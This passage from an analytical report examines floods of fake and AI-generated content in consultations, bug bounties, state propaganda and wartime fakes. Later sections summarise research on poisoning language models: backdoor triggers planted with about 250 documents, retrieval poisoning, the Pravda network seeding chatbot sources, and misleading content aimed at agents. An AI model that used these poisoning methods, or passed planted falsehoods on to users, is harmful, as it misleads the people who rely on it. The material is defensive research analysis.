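AI slop may not explain the whole decline. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that it made up about a fifth of the year's reports. Removing those reports would have raised the share of genuine ones only from 5% to about 6%. Either he and his colleagues failed to recognise many AI-written reports, or people were also sending more bad reports they had written themselves.

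The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to give people less reason to send junk. By April, Stenberg said there was less slop, but he was spending hours a day on a surge of security reports, many of them very good. Ending the rewards may have discouraged people hoping for easy money. AI tools had also become much better at finding real flaws.

Other projects have built up long queues of valid reports. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to the developers responsible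 but not marked as fixed, or about 22 for every fix. Some of the 4,866 may have been reported too recently to be fixed, and some repairs may be missing from the ledger.

Filtering out false reports doesn't shorten a queue of true ones. Sampling doesn't help either, because each report describes a different flaw and fixing one leaves the others open to attack. Developers can fix the most dangerous flaws first, but they have to work out which those are, and they still have to write and test each repair. AI can help with this work too, but until it speeds up repairs as much as it has sped up discovery, more honest reporting will lengthen the queue.

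### How many senders wanted confusion?

The table sorts the cases by the goal that best fits what is publicly known.

| Case | Most likely goal | What is known about the senders |
|---|---|---|
| UK vaping consultation | One-sided pressure | Unidentified |
| EU tobacco consultation | One-sided pressure, mixed with good faith | Philip Morris supplied a tool, and real people sent the texts |
| FCC comments | One-sided pressure from both sides | Industry-funded campaign, one student and others unidentified |
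| Marketing firms in the FCC case | Private gain | Identified; they were paid for comments |
| Ohio solar comments | One-sided pressure | Unidentified |
| False medical certificates in Brazil | Private gain | Individual claimants |
| False bug reports to curl | Mostly private gain | Individuals seeking rewards |
| Most of the 84 overloaded services | Good faith | Ordinary users |
| Valid AI-found flaws | Good faith | Security researchers and companies |
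| Mass information requests and voter-roll challenges | One-sided pressure, possibly delay | Organised campaigns |

None of these is a proven attempt to confuse an institution. The mass information requests come closest, because answering them takes up staff time even if the requesters learn nothing. But intent is hard to prove here too. In 2022 many US election offices received waves of near-identical requests for voting records after Mike Lindell, a businessman who claimed that the 2020 election had been stolen, urged his supporters to send them. Officials complained that the requests kept them from preparing for the midterm elections, but many senders probably believed they were investigating fraud.

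There is also no good evidence that fake messages changed the final decision in any of the consultation cases. The UK government removed them, the FCC had played down the count in advance, and the Ohio board gave other reasons for its decision. The damage is easier to see where staff must handle each item, as in the German courts and at curl.

These cases probably understate how often people try to cause confusion. Investigators established the motives in the FCC case only because they could legally demand documents, and the UK researchers could not get even the technical data. When a flood is one-sided, observers can also suspect whoever gains from the answer it favours. If a flooder splits convincing messages between both answers, observers have less reason to suspect anything, because the result may look like ordinary public disagreement.

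## Does flooding public debate confuse people?

An agency that runs a consultation receives every fake response, but on social media most posts reach almost nobody, and people who do see one may scroll past it. To know whether a flood confused the public, we need to know how much the flooder posted, how many people saw it, and how it affected their beliefs or actions. Researchers can often measure how much was posted, because posts leave records. Platforms keep most of the data on who saw the posts to themselves, and measuring the effect on people usually takes a survey or an experiment.

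### China's fabricated posts

In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts from the emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. Workers had sent most of these posts to the office to prove they had done their assignments. Chinese internet users call such writers the "50-cent party", after their rumoured pay per post, but the emails contained no sign of such payments. Staff at more than 200 government agencies wrote nearly all the posts, apparently as part of their jobs, and no bots seem to have been involved.

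These writers hardly ever argued with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had assumed that they did. About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions. Since the writers might have reported only the posts their bosses would like, King and colleagues also looked for similar accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties. There, 64% of posts were cheerleading and about 8% either argued or taunted foreign countries.

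The researchers then posed as ordinary users and asked the owners of the suspected accounts, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official name for this work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the known writers from Zhanggong and 19% of other users. Only 6.5% replied, but the close match between the first two groups suggests that the researchers had found the right accounts.

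The posts came in bursts. After deadly riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in mid-2013, the office sent an email about them at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts about local economic development and the "China Dream", President Xi Jinping's slogan. Another burst followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi in 2014. King and colleagues concluded that the government wanted to draw attention away from events that might bring people onto the streets. In the Harvard Magazine article *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, King compared the tactic to ending a family row by suggesting ice cream.

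The Shanshan emails are good evidence for this reading, because the posts had nothing to do with the riots. Most of the other large bursts are weaker evidence. The largest consisted of more than 18,000 posts honouring martyrs around Qingming, the festival when families tend graves. People have also used Qingming to protest, but a propaganda office would probably mark the festival anyway. King and colleagues accept that routine propaganda could explain some of the pattern.

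The researchers estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year by scaling up from one district, Zhanggong. They multiplied 30,215 leaked posts from one year by about five, because they had found about five times as many accounts of the relevant type in the district as the leaked emails revealed. This gave 0.53 posts per internet user there. They applied that rate to the surrounding province and then scaled up to China's 618 million internet users.

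The rate rose from 0.53 to 0.73 because the researchers multiplied it by one figure for the province's internet users (about 20 million) and then divided by a lower one (14.7 million). Keeping the rate at 0.53 gives about 328 million posts. Whether Zhanggong is typical matters more, since the whole estimate is based on that one district.

King and colleagues also say that the government writes one in every 178 posts on commercial social media sites. They compared all 448 million fabricated posts with the 80 billion posts on commercial sites, but they estimate that only 212 million of the fabricated posts appeared there, or about one in 380. Such a small share, spread evenly over the year, could not drown out a national conversation, though the posts might still fill a local forum for an evening. Slightly more than half the fabricated posts went to government websites, where they made up a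 much larger share of the comments.

King and colleagues provide the best evidence that a government has flooded public debate to distract people. Their study doesn't show how many people saw the posts, and they say they could not measure how distracting the posts were.

### Flooding as censorship

Margaret Roberts, one of the three, developed the idea in her book *Censored*. She treats censorship in China less as a ban than as a tax on information, which people can avoid with enough effort. Censorship can work through fear of punishment or through friction, such as a blocked website or a slow connection, which makes information harder to reach. It can also work through flooding, which makes other material easier to reach.

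Visible censorship can backfire. Roberts compared similar users who had written similar posts and found that those whose posts were censored were more likely to keep writing about the topic. In an experiment, people who saw a notice that an article was blocked tried harder to read about its subject. Flooding gives people no such sign that there is something to look for. In an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts argued that most internet users are impatient, so small differences in convenience can greatly affect what they read.

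Roberts has better evidence for friction than for flooding. In a 2015 survey of Chinese city-dwellers, only 5% had ever bypassed the national firewall, and most of the others said they didn't know how or had no reason to. For flooding, she showed that newspapers ran near-identical stories at sensitive times, in line with leaked instructions. This is better evidence of what the government published than of what readers missed.

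Talgatova (2026) groups flooding with censorship and propaganda as ways to "obscure some true signal", much as in the jamming models. But reading about martyrs instead of a riot doesn't confuse a person about the riot, though it may leave her unaware that it happened.

### AI fakes in the war with Iran

The war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 produced far more AI-generated material than earlier conflicts. Brookings estimated the increase using Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write for posts on X. More than 5,000 notes mentioned AI in the first weeks of the war. Over a two-month period, about 8% of notes did, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. The increase had started before the war, and notes that mention AI may be wrong about it. The search also counted notes containing words such as "bot", yet more than 90% of notes were still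 about something else.

Counts of the fakes depend on what people counted. According to The Decoder, the New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in two weeks. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) found more than 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in a pro-Iranian campaign in the first week, with 145 million views. Cyabra sells tools for detecting such campaigns, so it has an interest in large numbers. It may also have separately counted copies that the newspaper treated as one fake. Estimates of total views range from tens of millions (ABC 17 News) to hundreds of millions (BBC Verify).

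A campaign can reach a large audience without confusing it. RRM Canada, a government unit that monitors foreign interference, estimated that about 200 million users saw at least one of the AI-made Lego-style cartoons attacking Donald Trump in March 2026. Accounts in Russia and Iran supplied only about 4% of the views it counted, so the cartoons spread mostly through accounts elsewhere. Viewers may have found the cartoons funny or persuasive, but they were obviously not footage of the war.

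Another campaign seems to have drawn little engagement from real users, although some of its posts got tens of thousands of views. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) exposed a network of more than 50 fake profiles on X that used AI to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. Some of the network's activity coincided with Israel's strikes in June 2025.

Better signs of confusion come from the aftermath of an attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, which killed at least 168 people. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that when users asked Grok, X's chatbot, about a genuine photograph of the destruction, it kept saying for hours that the picture was old. People used its answer to accuse news outlets of a hoax. Meanwhile, Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI-generated picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Some people rejected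 real evidence of the attack and others accepted a fake, although nobody knows how many did either. The Decoder reports that Der Spiegel and other German publications also mistakenly ran AI-generated images supplied through an Iranian agency network.

The supply of genuine material seems to matter as well. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, fact-checkers looked for recycled images in the first hours and found none, according to EDMO's *The first AI war*. People in Tehran had posted so many real pictures that there was no gap for old ones to fill, though some users wrongly called the real pictures fake. AI-generated scenes spread within a day, once Iran had retaliated. In 2026, satellite companies worsened a shortage of reliable information by delaying images of the region by two weeks instead of four days, which gave fabricated satellite pictures more time to circulate before anyone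 could check them.

### Wasting people's attention

Some flooding campaigns target the people who check claims. In 2024 the Finnish company CheckFirst and the non-profit group Reset Tech described a pro-Russian campaign they named Operation Overload. Its senders posed as concerned citizens, emailed fabricated stories and videos to newsrooms and fact-checkers, and asked them to verify the material. By then they had contacted more than 800 organisations. CheckFirst later counted 230 fakes in the year to June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. This was a rise from about 20 a month to about 65, and CheckFirst attributed much of the increase to consumer AI tools.

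The campaign uses up fact-checkers' capacity to verify claims, and when they publish their findings, they expose the fake to people it might never have reached otherwise. But these figures measure what the senders produced, not the checks that fact-checkers gave up. Fact-checkers who recognise the campaign's style can also deal with many of its fakes together, as control-room operators do when software mutes related alerts.

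Flooders can also repeat one message instead of writing many. On X, a user can undo a repost and repost the same item, which may put it in front of followers again. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied this tactic in 4.43 billion reposts of posts that X had classified as Japanese, from April 2025 to March 2026. Nearly 900,000 posts were reposted three or more times by at least one user. Counting each user and each post they repeated this way as a pair, 8,685 habitual accounts produced 88% of the pairs.

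Repetition did little to widen a post's audience. Toya and colleagues matched posts that an account reposted repeatedly early on with similar posts that were not repeatedly reposted, and compared how many different people reacted over a week. When the reposting account normally drew little response, the repeated posts drew reactions from less than half as many people as the others. They did somewhat better when the account had a large audience and started repeating within the first hour. But when the researchers compared them with posts that an account of similar reach had reposted only once, the average difference almost disappeared. The researchers could not tell whether repetition had any causal effect, since some users may repeat posts because those posts are failing.

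Groups of habitual accounts that converged on the same posts made 83% of the repeats, and 98% of those went to posts written only in Chinese characters. Toya and colleagues judged these posts to be mainly commercial spam, such as investment offers and links to adult videos, rather than political content, although they based this partly on reading samples. Political posts were common too, at more than 150,000, but about four in five were repeated by only one user, who might be a propagandist or just an enthusiast.

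The study found no evidence that repeated reposts took reach from other content. However, its data did not include views and covered only posts with at least 1,000 reactions. A post that a flood had buried would probably not have received that many, so the study could easily have missed this harm.

### Does false news make people doubt true news?

Alfano and Klincewicz predicted in Asia Times that people would get better at spotting AI slop but would also mistake authentic material for slop more often. Several experiments are relevant to this prediction, though most used ordinary false news or a single fake video.

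Sacha Altay, Benjamin Lyons and Ariana Modirrousta-Galian came closest to testing a flood. In experiments with 2,735 Americans, published in 2024, they varied the share of false headlines among those each person rated, from 17% to 83%. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards and overestimated their ability to spot fakes. But they rated the headlines as no more or less accurate, and were just as good at telling true from false.

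These results are mostly reassuring. Unlike the reader in the simple model of a random flood, participants could partly judge a headline by its content, which protected the true ones. Their lower trust may have been reasonable given what they had just read, but it would be harmful if they applied it to reliable outlets. Because participants had to read everything, the experiments could not show whether a flood stops readers from finding true reports.

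A fake can also leave people unwilling to judge. In a 2020 study of about 2,000 people in the UK, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick used a fake video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Only about one in six participants believed Obama had said it. About a third of those who watched a deceptive clip were unsure whether he had, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw a version that revealed the trick. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, but this link is weaker evidence, because distrustful people may be more likely to say they don't know.

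Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt true information. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help them identify fakes, but it made them more likely to think that real videos were fake. Emma Hoes and colleagues found in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. Some of the doubt that people attribute to floods may therefore come from well-meant efforts to warn about them.

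### Who gains when people doubt real evidence?

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for what a dishonest person gains when fakes are so common that he can dismiss real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can benefit from this. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about a real politician's scandal. Some then read an invented response in which the politician said that nobody can tell what is true any more, called the story a smear by opponents, or apologised. For others, the politician said nothing.

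In experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, politicians who called a true story about a scandal false gained support, including among people from the other party. This worked better than apologising or staying silent. It was effective when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen video evidence. The experiments took place before convincing AI-generated video became common, so video may now offer less protection against false denials. During the war with Iran, even people trying to verify footage used unreliable AI detectors to dismiss authentic images.

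The false denials did not reduce general trust in the media. The experiments compared different responses to a scandal, but did not vary how many fakes voters had seen. They therefore show that false denials help the accused, but not whether flooding makes those denials more effective. That seems likely, because a denial is more plausible when everyone has recently seen a convincing fake, but testing it would require exposing people to a flood of fakes first.

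### Can a quiet, persistent message change minds?

In a flood of AI-generated content, people mostly see passing remarks mixed in with other material. The closest experiment on AI persuasion suggests that such remarks have little effect on opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, from November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them moved opinions by 21 points.

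AI can therefore be very persuasive when someone gives it their attention for a whole conversation, but a scrolling reader doesn't do that. The study measured movement towards one answer, so it provides little evidence about doubt. A person could keep the same opinion for eight weeks but become less sure of it, or stop reading about the subject.

### The argument over AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents could do more than flood a debate with posts. The agents they describe keep stable identities, coordinate while varying what they say, learn from people's reactions and need little supervision. Such a swarm could join communities, win followers and make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. It could also drive critics out of public life by harassing them. The researchers present these harms as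 possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond.

Its best evidence covers the separate abilities that a swarm would combine. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a real campaign in which a state-backed propaganda site published more articles after it started using AI, and survey participants found the articles no less credible than before. These results show that AI can persuade people and can increase output without an obvious loss of quality, but not that a hidden network can do both at once to people who never agreed to a conversation.

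Sceptics have better evidence about what past campaigns achieved. Gregory Eady and colleagues linked a survey of about 1,500 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and they detected no effect on attitudes or voting. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that generative AI will make little difference, because false content was already plentiful and easy to produce, and its spread is limited by how many people want it or come across it.

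The study of repeated reposts supports the sceptics, since posts spread further when the accounts sharing them had larger audiences, but not when they were repeated more often. Schroeder and colleagues could reply that human operators were too slow and expensive to build large audiences, whereas AI agents can spend years doing so. They also note that the Russian agency wanted to sow uncertainty and distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout would miss. This limits what can be concluded from Eady's result, but it isn't evidence that the agency succeeded.

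Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect campaigns run by people with AI help to come first, because local knowledge and access to trusted accounts are still hard to automate.

The eight-week experiment is evidence against one part of the warning, that persistent agents could shift opinions gradually without anyone noticing. But its participants heard from only one chatbot and knew it was a chatbot. Schroeder and colleagues are more worried about people who hear the same thing from twenty apparent neighbours and treat them as independent sources. To test that, researchers would have to vary the number of fake people in a community while keeping their arguments the same, and ask the real members what they believed and how sure they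 were.

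## Do AI readers help against a flood, or become its target?

Floods work partly because people don't have time to read everything. AI tools read much faster, and a model can get through all 10,000 responses to the agency's consultation in an afternoon. But many people now ask chatbots what is true, so a flooder who misleads a model can mislead its users without reaching any of them directly.

### What a tireless reader can do

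A model that reads every response will come across the engineer's letter about the ambulance route, which an official reading a small sample would probably miss. It can also group the other responses by meaning, so that reworded copies end up together and the official reads each argument once, however many people sent it.

Grouping doesn't show whether similar letters come from one flooder or from many people who agree. A tool that reduces the letters to 30 themes may also drop a point that only one engineer made. And a flooder can respond by inventing a thousand different obstacles, each in its own letter, which leaves the agency with a thousand claims to check.

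The UK government has built a tool called Consult that sorts consultation responses into themes. In its first live use, in 2025, it sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and officials checked every response. Consult's F1 score, which falls when a tool misses themes or assigns wrong ones, was 0.76 out of 1. Later that year it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

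These trials tested only whether Consult can correctly interpret what people write, so they don't show whether it can handle a flood. The flagged responses to the vaping consultation had empty comment boxes, so Consult would have had nothing to sort in them.

AI tools have been less reliable at tracing claims to their sources. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked where each came from. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, although an ordinary Google search found the originals easily. That October, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 AI answers to news questions and found serious sourcing problems in 31%.

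Models have improved a great deal since then, but researchers rarely test them against an adversary. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies related to using AI to investigate public sources. Most of the work dealt with collecting and analysing material, and much less with verifying it. More than 20 studies named invented facts as a problem, but only one measured how often a complete investigation system produced them, finding a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. None of the tests of AI agents included hostile material.

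### Planting text in training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the open web, so a flooder can publish material in the hope that developers will train on it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each cover about two billion pages. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found 37 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Flooders can also reach models through Wikipedia, which most developers use too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages.

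Developers filter these archives and remove duplicates, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model. To check whether known propaganda articles had reached one, DFRLab gave their opening sentences to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The model completed almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not complete articles from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so volume alone was evidently not enough to make the model memorise them.

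The test could not measure Pravda's effect, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. It also measured only what the model could recite, and a model that has memorised an article may still answer correctly when asked whether the laboratories exist.

A few documents can have a large effect if nothing competes with them. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes on ordinary text plus documents that paired a rare phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the planted documents were a far smaller share of its data, but the trigger worked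 just as well.

This result doesn't establish that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large models, though DFRLab cites it as evidence that they can. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, which was small by 2025 standards. The models also behaved normally unless someone used the trigger phrase. The planted documents had no competition from other training text about that phrase, whereas on an ordinary topic, such as who shot down Flight 17, they would compete with thousands of other documents. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can change a model's answers about Flight 17. They might have more effect on answers about an invented event or person that nobody else has written about.

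### Getting into the search results

Most chatbots can now search the web before they answer. They typically read only a few of the pages they could find, so a flooder needs to get into those few results but needn't outnumber the rest of the web. In a 2024 experiment, Wei Zou and colleagues added five misleading texts per question to a database of millions. A model that searched the database then gave their chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. But they wrote each text for a particular question, which is harder when the flooder doesn't know what people will ask.

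A new false story can need even less volume to get into AI tools' answers. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. People had had little time to publish a correction that the tools could find.

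### Was the Pravda network built for chatbots?

The Pravda network's sites copy all their material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translate it automatically and republish it. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimates that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, based on two days of articles from ten of its 97 sites. The estimate is rough, since one site supplied over half of the articles in the sample. It is probably also too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published more in two days than all ten sampled sites together.

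The American Sunlight Project suspects that the network's operators meant the sites for AI models, because the sites are so hard for people to use. They have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. One had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. But a contractor paid by the article might also build cheap sites that nobody reads. The project considered other motives, such as saturating the web or making claims seem more credible by repeating them across many sources.

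In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, stated as fact that the Pravda network deliberately targets AI chatbots. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists had the idea, but he doesn't mention Pravda in it. NewsGuard also asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread.

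In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and that it had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

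Later audits looked beyond Pravda. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested four chatbots in five languages on the war in Ukraine, with neutral, slanted and openly pro-Russian versions of each question. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined four AI search assistants' answers about Latvia's 2026 election.

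| Audit | Answers | Answers repeating false or contested claims | Russian or other hostile-state sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 450 | 33% | Pravda links in 12% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5% | Pravda links in 8% of answers |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Not measured | Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of answers, but only two Pravda links |
| GDI | 256 | About 70%, including answers that expressed doubt | No comparable figure |
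| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | No rate given; answers "generally factual" | Hostile-state sources in 4% to 35% of answers, depending on language; Pravda made up 1% of those citations |

The rates of repetition differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions and counted answers differently. GDI chose topics where a chatbot would find little except propaganda. It also counted an answer as repetition if it attributed a claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. About 34% of Mistral's answers and 20% of Claude's presented the claim as true. Mistral also gave inconsistent answers when the researchers asked it eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some confirmed the capture and others reported no evidence of it.

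Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained the Pravda citations better than manipulation did. They expected successful manipulation to show up across all kinds of questions, but all 34 answers with Pravda links came from the ten narrow questions and none from the three about well-known claims. This pattern fits both explanations, because a flooder would probably succeed first where it has the least competition. Somebody also has to fill a data void, and a Lawfare article describes how a false story can do so once enough fringe sites have copied it.

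Their argument about intent is better. Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, while a network designed to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But when copying takes almost no resources, an operator can fill many voids without aiming at them, so the network's purpose remains unproven.

The low average in this study also hides large differences between chatbots. Copilot cited Pravda in 27% of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. Counting Pravda links therefore misses most of these answers, whose false claims may have come from other websites, training data or the model's own guesses.

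Data voids are a poor explanation for why assistants cite hostile-state sources in general. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found these sources most often in answers on well-documented topics. The assistants cited them in 34.6% of answers to questions in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, although a campaign to influence the vote might be expected to raise it. A more likely explanation for the high rate in Russian is that Russian state media publish a large share of the news available in the language, so assistants find their coverage when they search in Russian.

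The wording of a question also affects which sources appear in the answer. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. A user who already holds that view is therefore more likely to get sources that reinforce it.

In a small test, blocking known propaganda sites had little effect on Claude's answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. Claude still agreed with the contested claim about as often, perhaps because other sites had copied the same stories.

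### Do models count sources or judge them?

If a model finds ten pages that support one answer and two that support another, it should check whether the ten are independent and how reliable each source is. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein tested part of this in 2024 by giving models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page's text was to the question. They largely ignored signs of quality that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

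Models take some account of who is speaking. In a January 2026 study, Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert gave 13 openly downloadable models conflicting claims from different sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference. A one-sided flood exploits this weakness by repeating a claim without adding new evidence.

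The weakness may be fixable. Schuster and colleagues devised a method that cut the effect of repetition by up to 99.8% while largely preserving the models' preferences for credible sources. A flooder would then have to make its copies look like separate sources.

An attacker could also publish fewer pages that look more trustworthy. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study in which the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet that presents itself as a human rights group. Demos warned about people placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will treat it as reliable.

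### Should AI agents check facts themselves?

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that AI agents need built-in fact-checking. Security researchers have mostly looked for hidden instructions, such as a command on a web page to send money to a stranger. But a seller can also get an agent to send money by falsely promising a refund. The promise contains no instruction, so a filter for instructions will miss it.

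He proposed that an agent first decide which claims are worth checking, since every check takes time and money. It would then look for other evidence, find out who is behind the source, decide what to believe and explain its decision to the user.

To test the idea, he gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average, the models included 89% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 included the fewest, at 62%. Adding a sentence that refuted the document lowered the average to 39%. Adding a warning about the source instead lowered it to 15%, and adding both lowered it to 5%.

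These figures show what agents can do with good corrections, but Schlichtkrull wrote the corrections, so the agents didn't have to find them. He notes that the best automated systems at the time verified only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. Every document in the test was also misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, even though a useful agent has to accept true documents as well.

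The test also did not include a flood. An agent that checks a claim by searching the web may find more of the flooder's pages and take them as confirmation. This is especially likely just after a disaster, when people want to donate before reliable information is available. The models passed on nearly all the fake charity appeals in the test.

Checking the source may work better against volume. Once an agent identifies who runs Pravda's 97 sites, it can treat their millions of articles as copies from one publisher. If the flooder sets up new sites under new names, the agent can give less weight to sites with no history, though this also disadvantages honest newcomers.

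### Has checking become as cheap as writing?

The paid Russian commenters had to write about one comment every five minutes. At $10 an hour, each comment would cost roughly 80 cents. A model priced at $5 per million tokens (word fragments) can write a 100-word comment for less than a tenth of a cent. The cost of writing a comment has fallen about a thousandfold.

Reading responses now takes much less human time too. If an official needed two minutes to read and sort each response, the 50,000 responses to the water review would have taken nearly 1,700 hours. With Consult, experts spent 22 hours checking the results. An agency that only wants to know what people wrote can therefore come close to keeping up with a flood.

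The cost of checking whether a claim is true has fallen by less. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that splits a long answer into separate facts and searches Google for each. It cost 19 cents per answer, about a twentieth of the $4 for human raters. It agreed with the raters on 72% of the facts, and when the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, the system was right in 76. Cheaper models may have widened the saving since then, but they have also made writing cheaper. AI can now draft Community Notes too, although people still rate them.

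Wei's system could check only facts that reliable pages already covered. Someone who wants to know whether a respondent exists, or what happened in a town an hour ago, needs evidence that may not be online yet. An AI agent can phone a witness, but the witness still has to answer, and the agent has to work out whether the witness is genuine. AI has done least to reduce the work these checks take, so a flooder has the greatest advantage with claims about private individuals and very recent events.

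## Which ways of combining reports survive hostile input?

An agency that can't check most of its responses depends on the rule it uses to combine them. In the running example, a full count usually still picks the right option despite 9,000 random responses, but a much smaller one-sided flood can defeat it. The 1,000 honest respondents give the right option an average lead of 200, so about 201 responses that all name the wrong option would reverse it. The honest lead typically varies by about 31, so a flooder who wanted a 95% chance of success would send about 250.

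More accurate respondents disagree less, so they are harder to outvote.

| Honest respondents who are right | Average lead among 1,000 | Fakes needed for a tie | Fakes as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 200 | 17% |
| 70% | 400 | 400 | 29% |
| 90% | 800 | 800 | 44% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

### Means, medians and breakdown points

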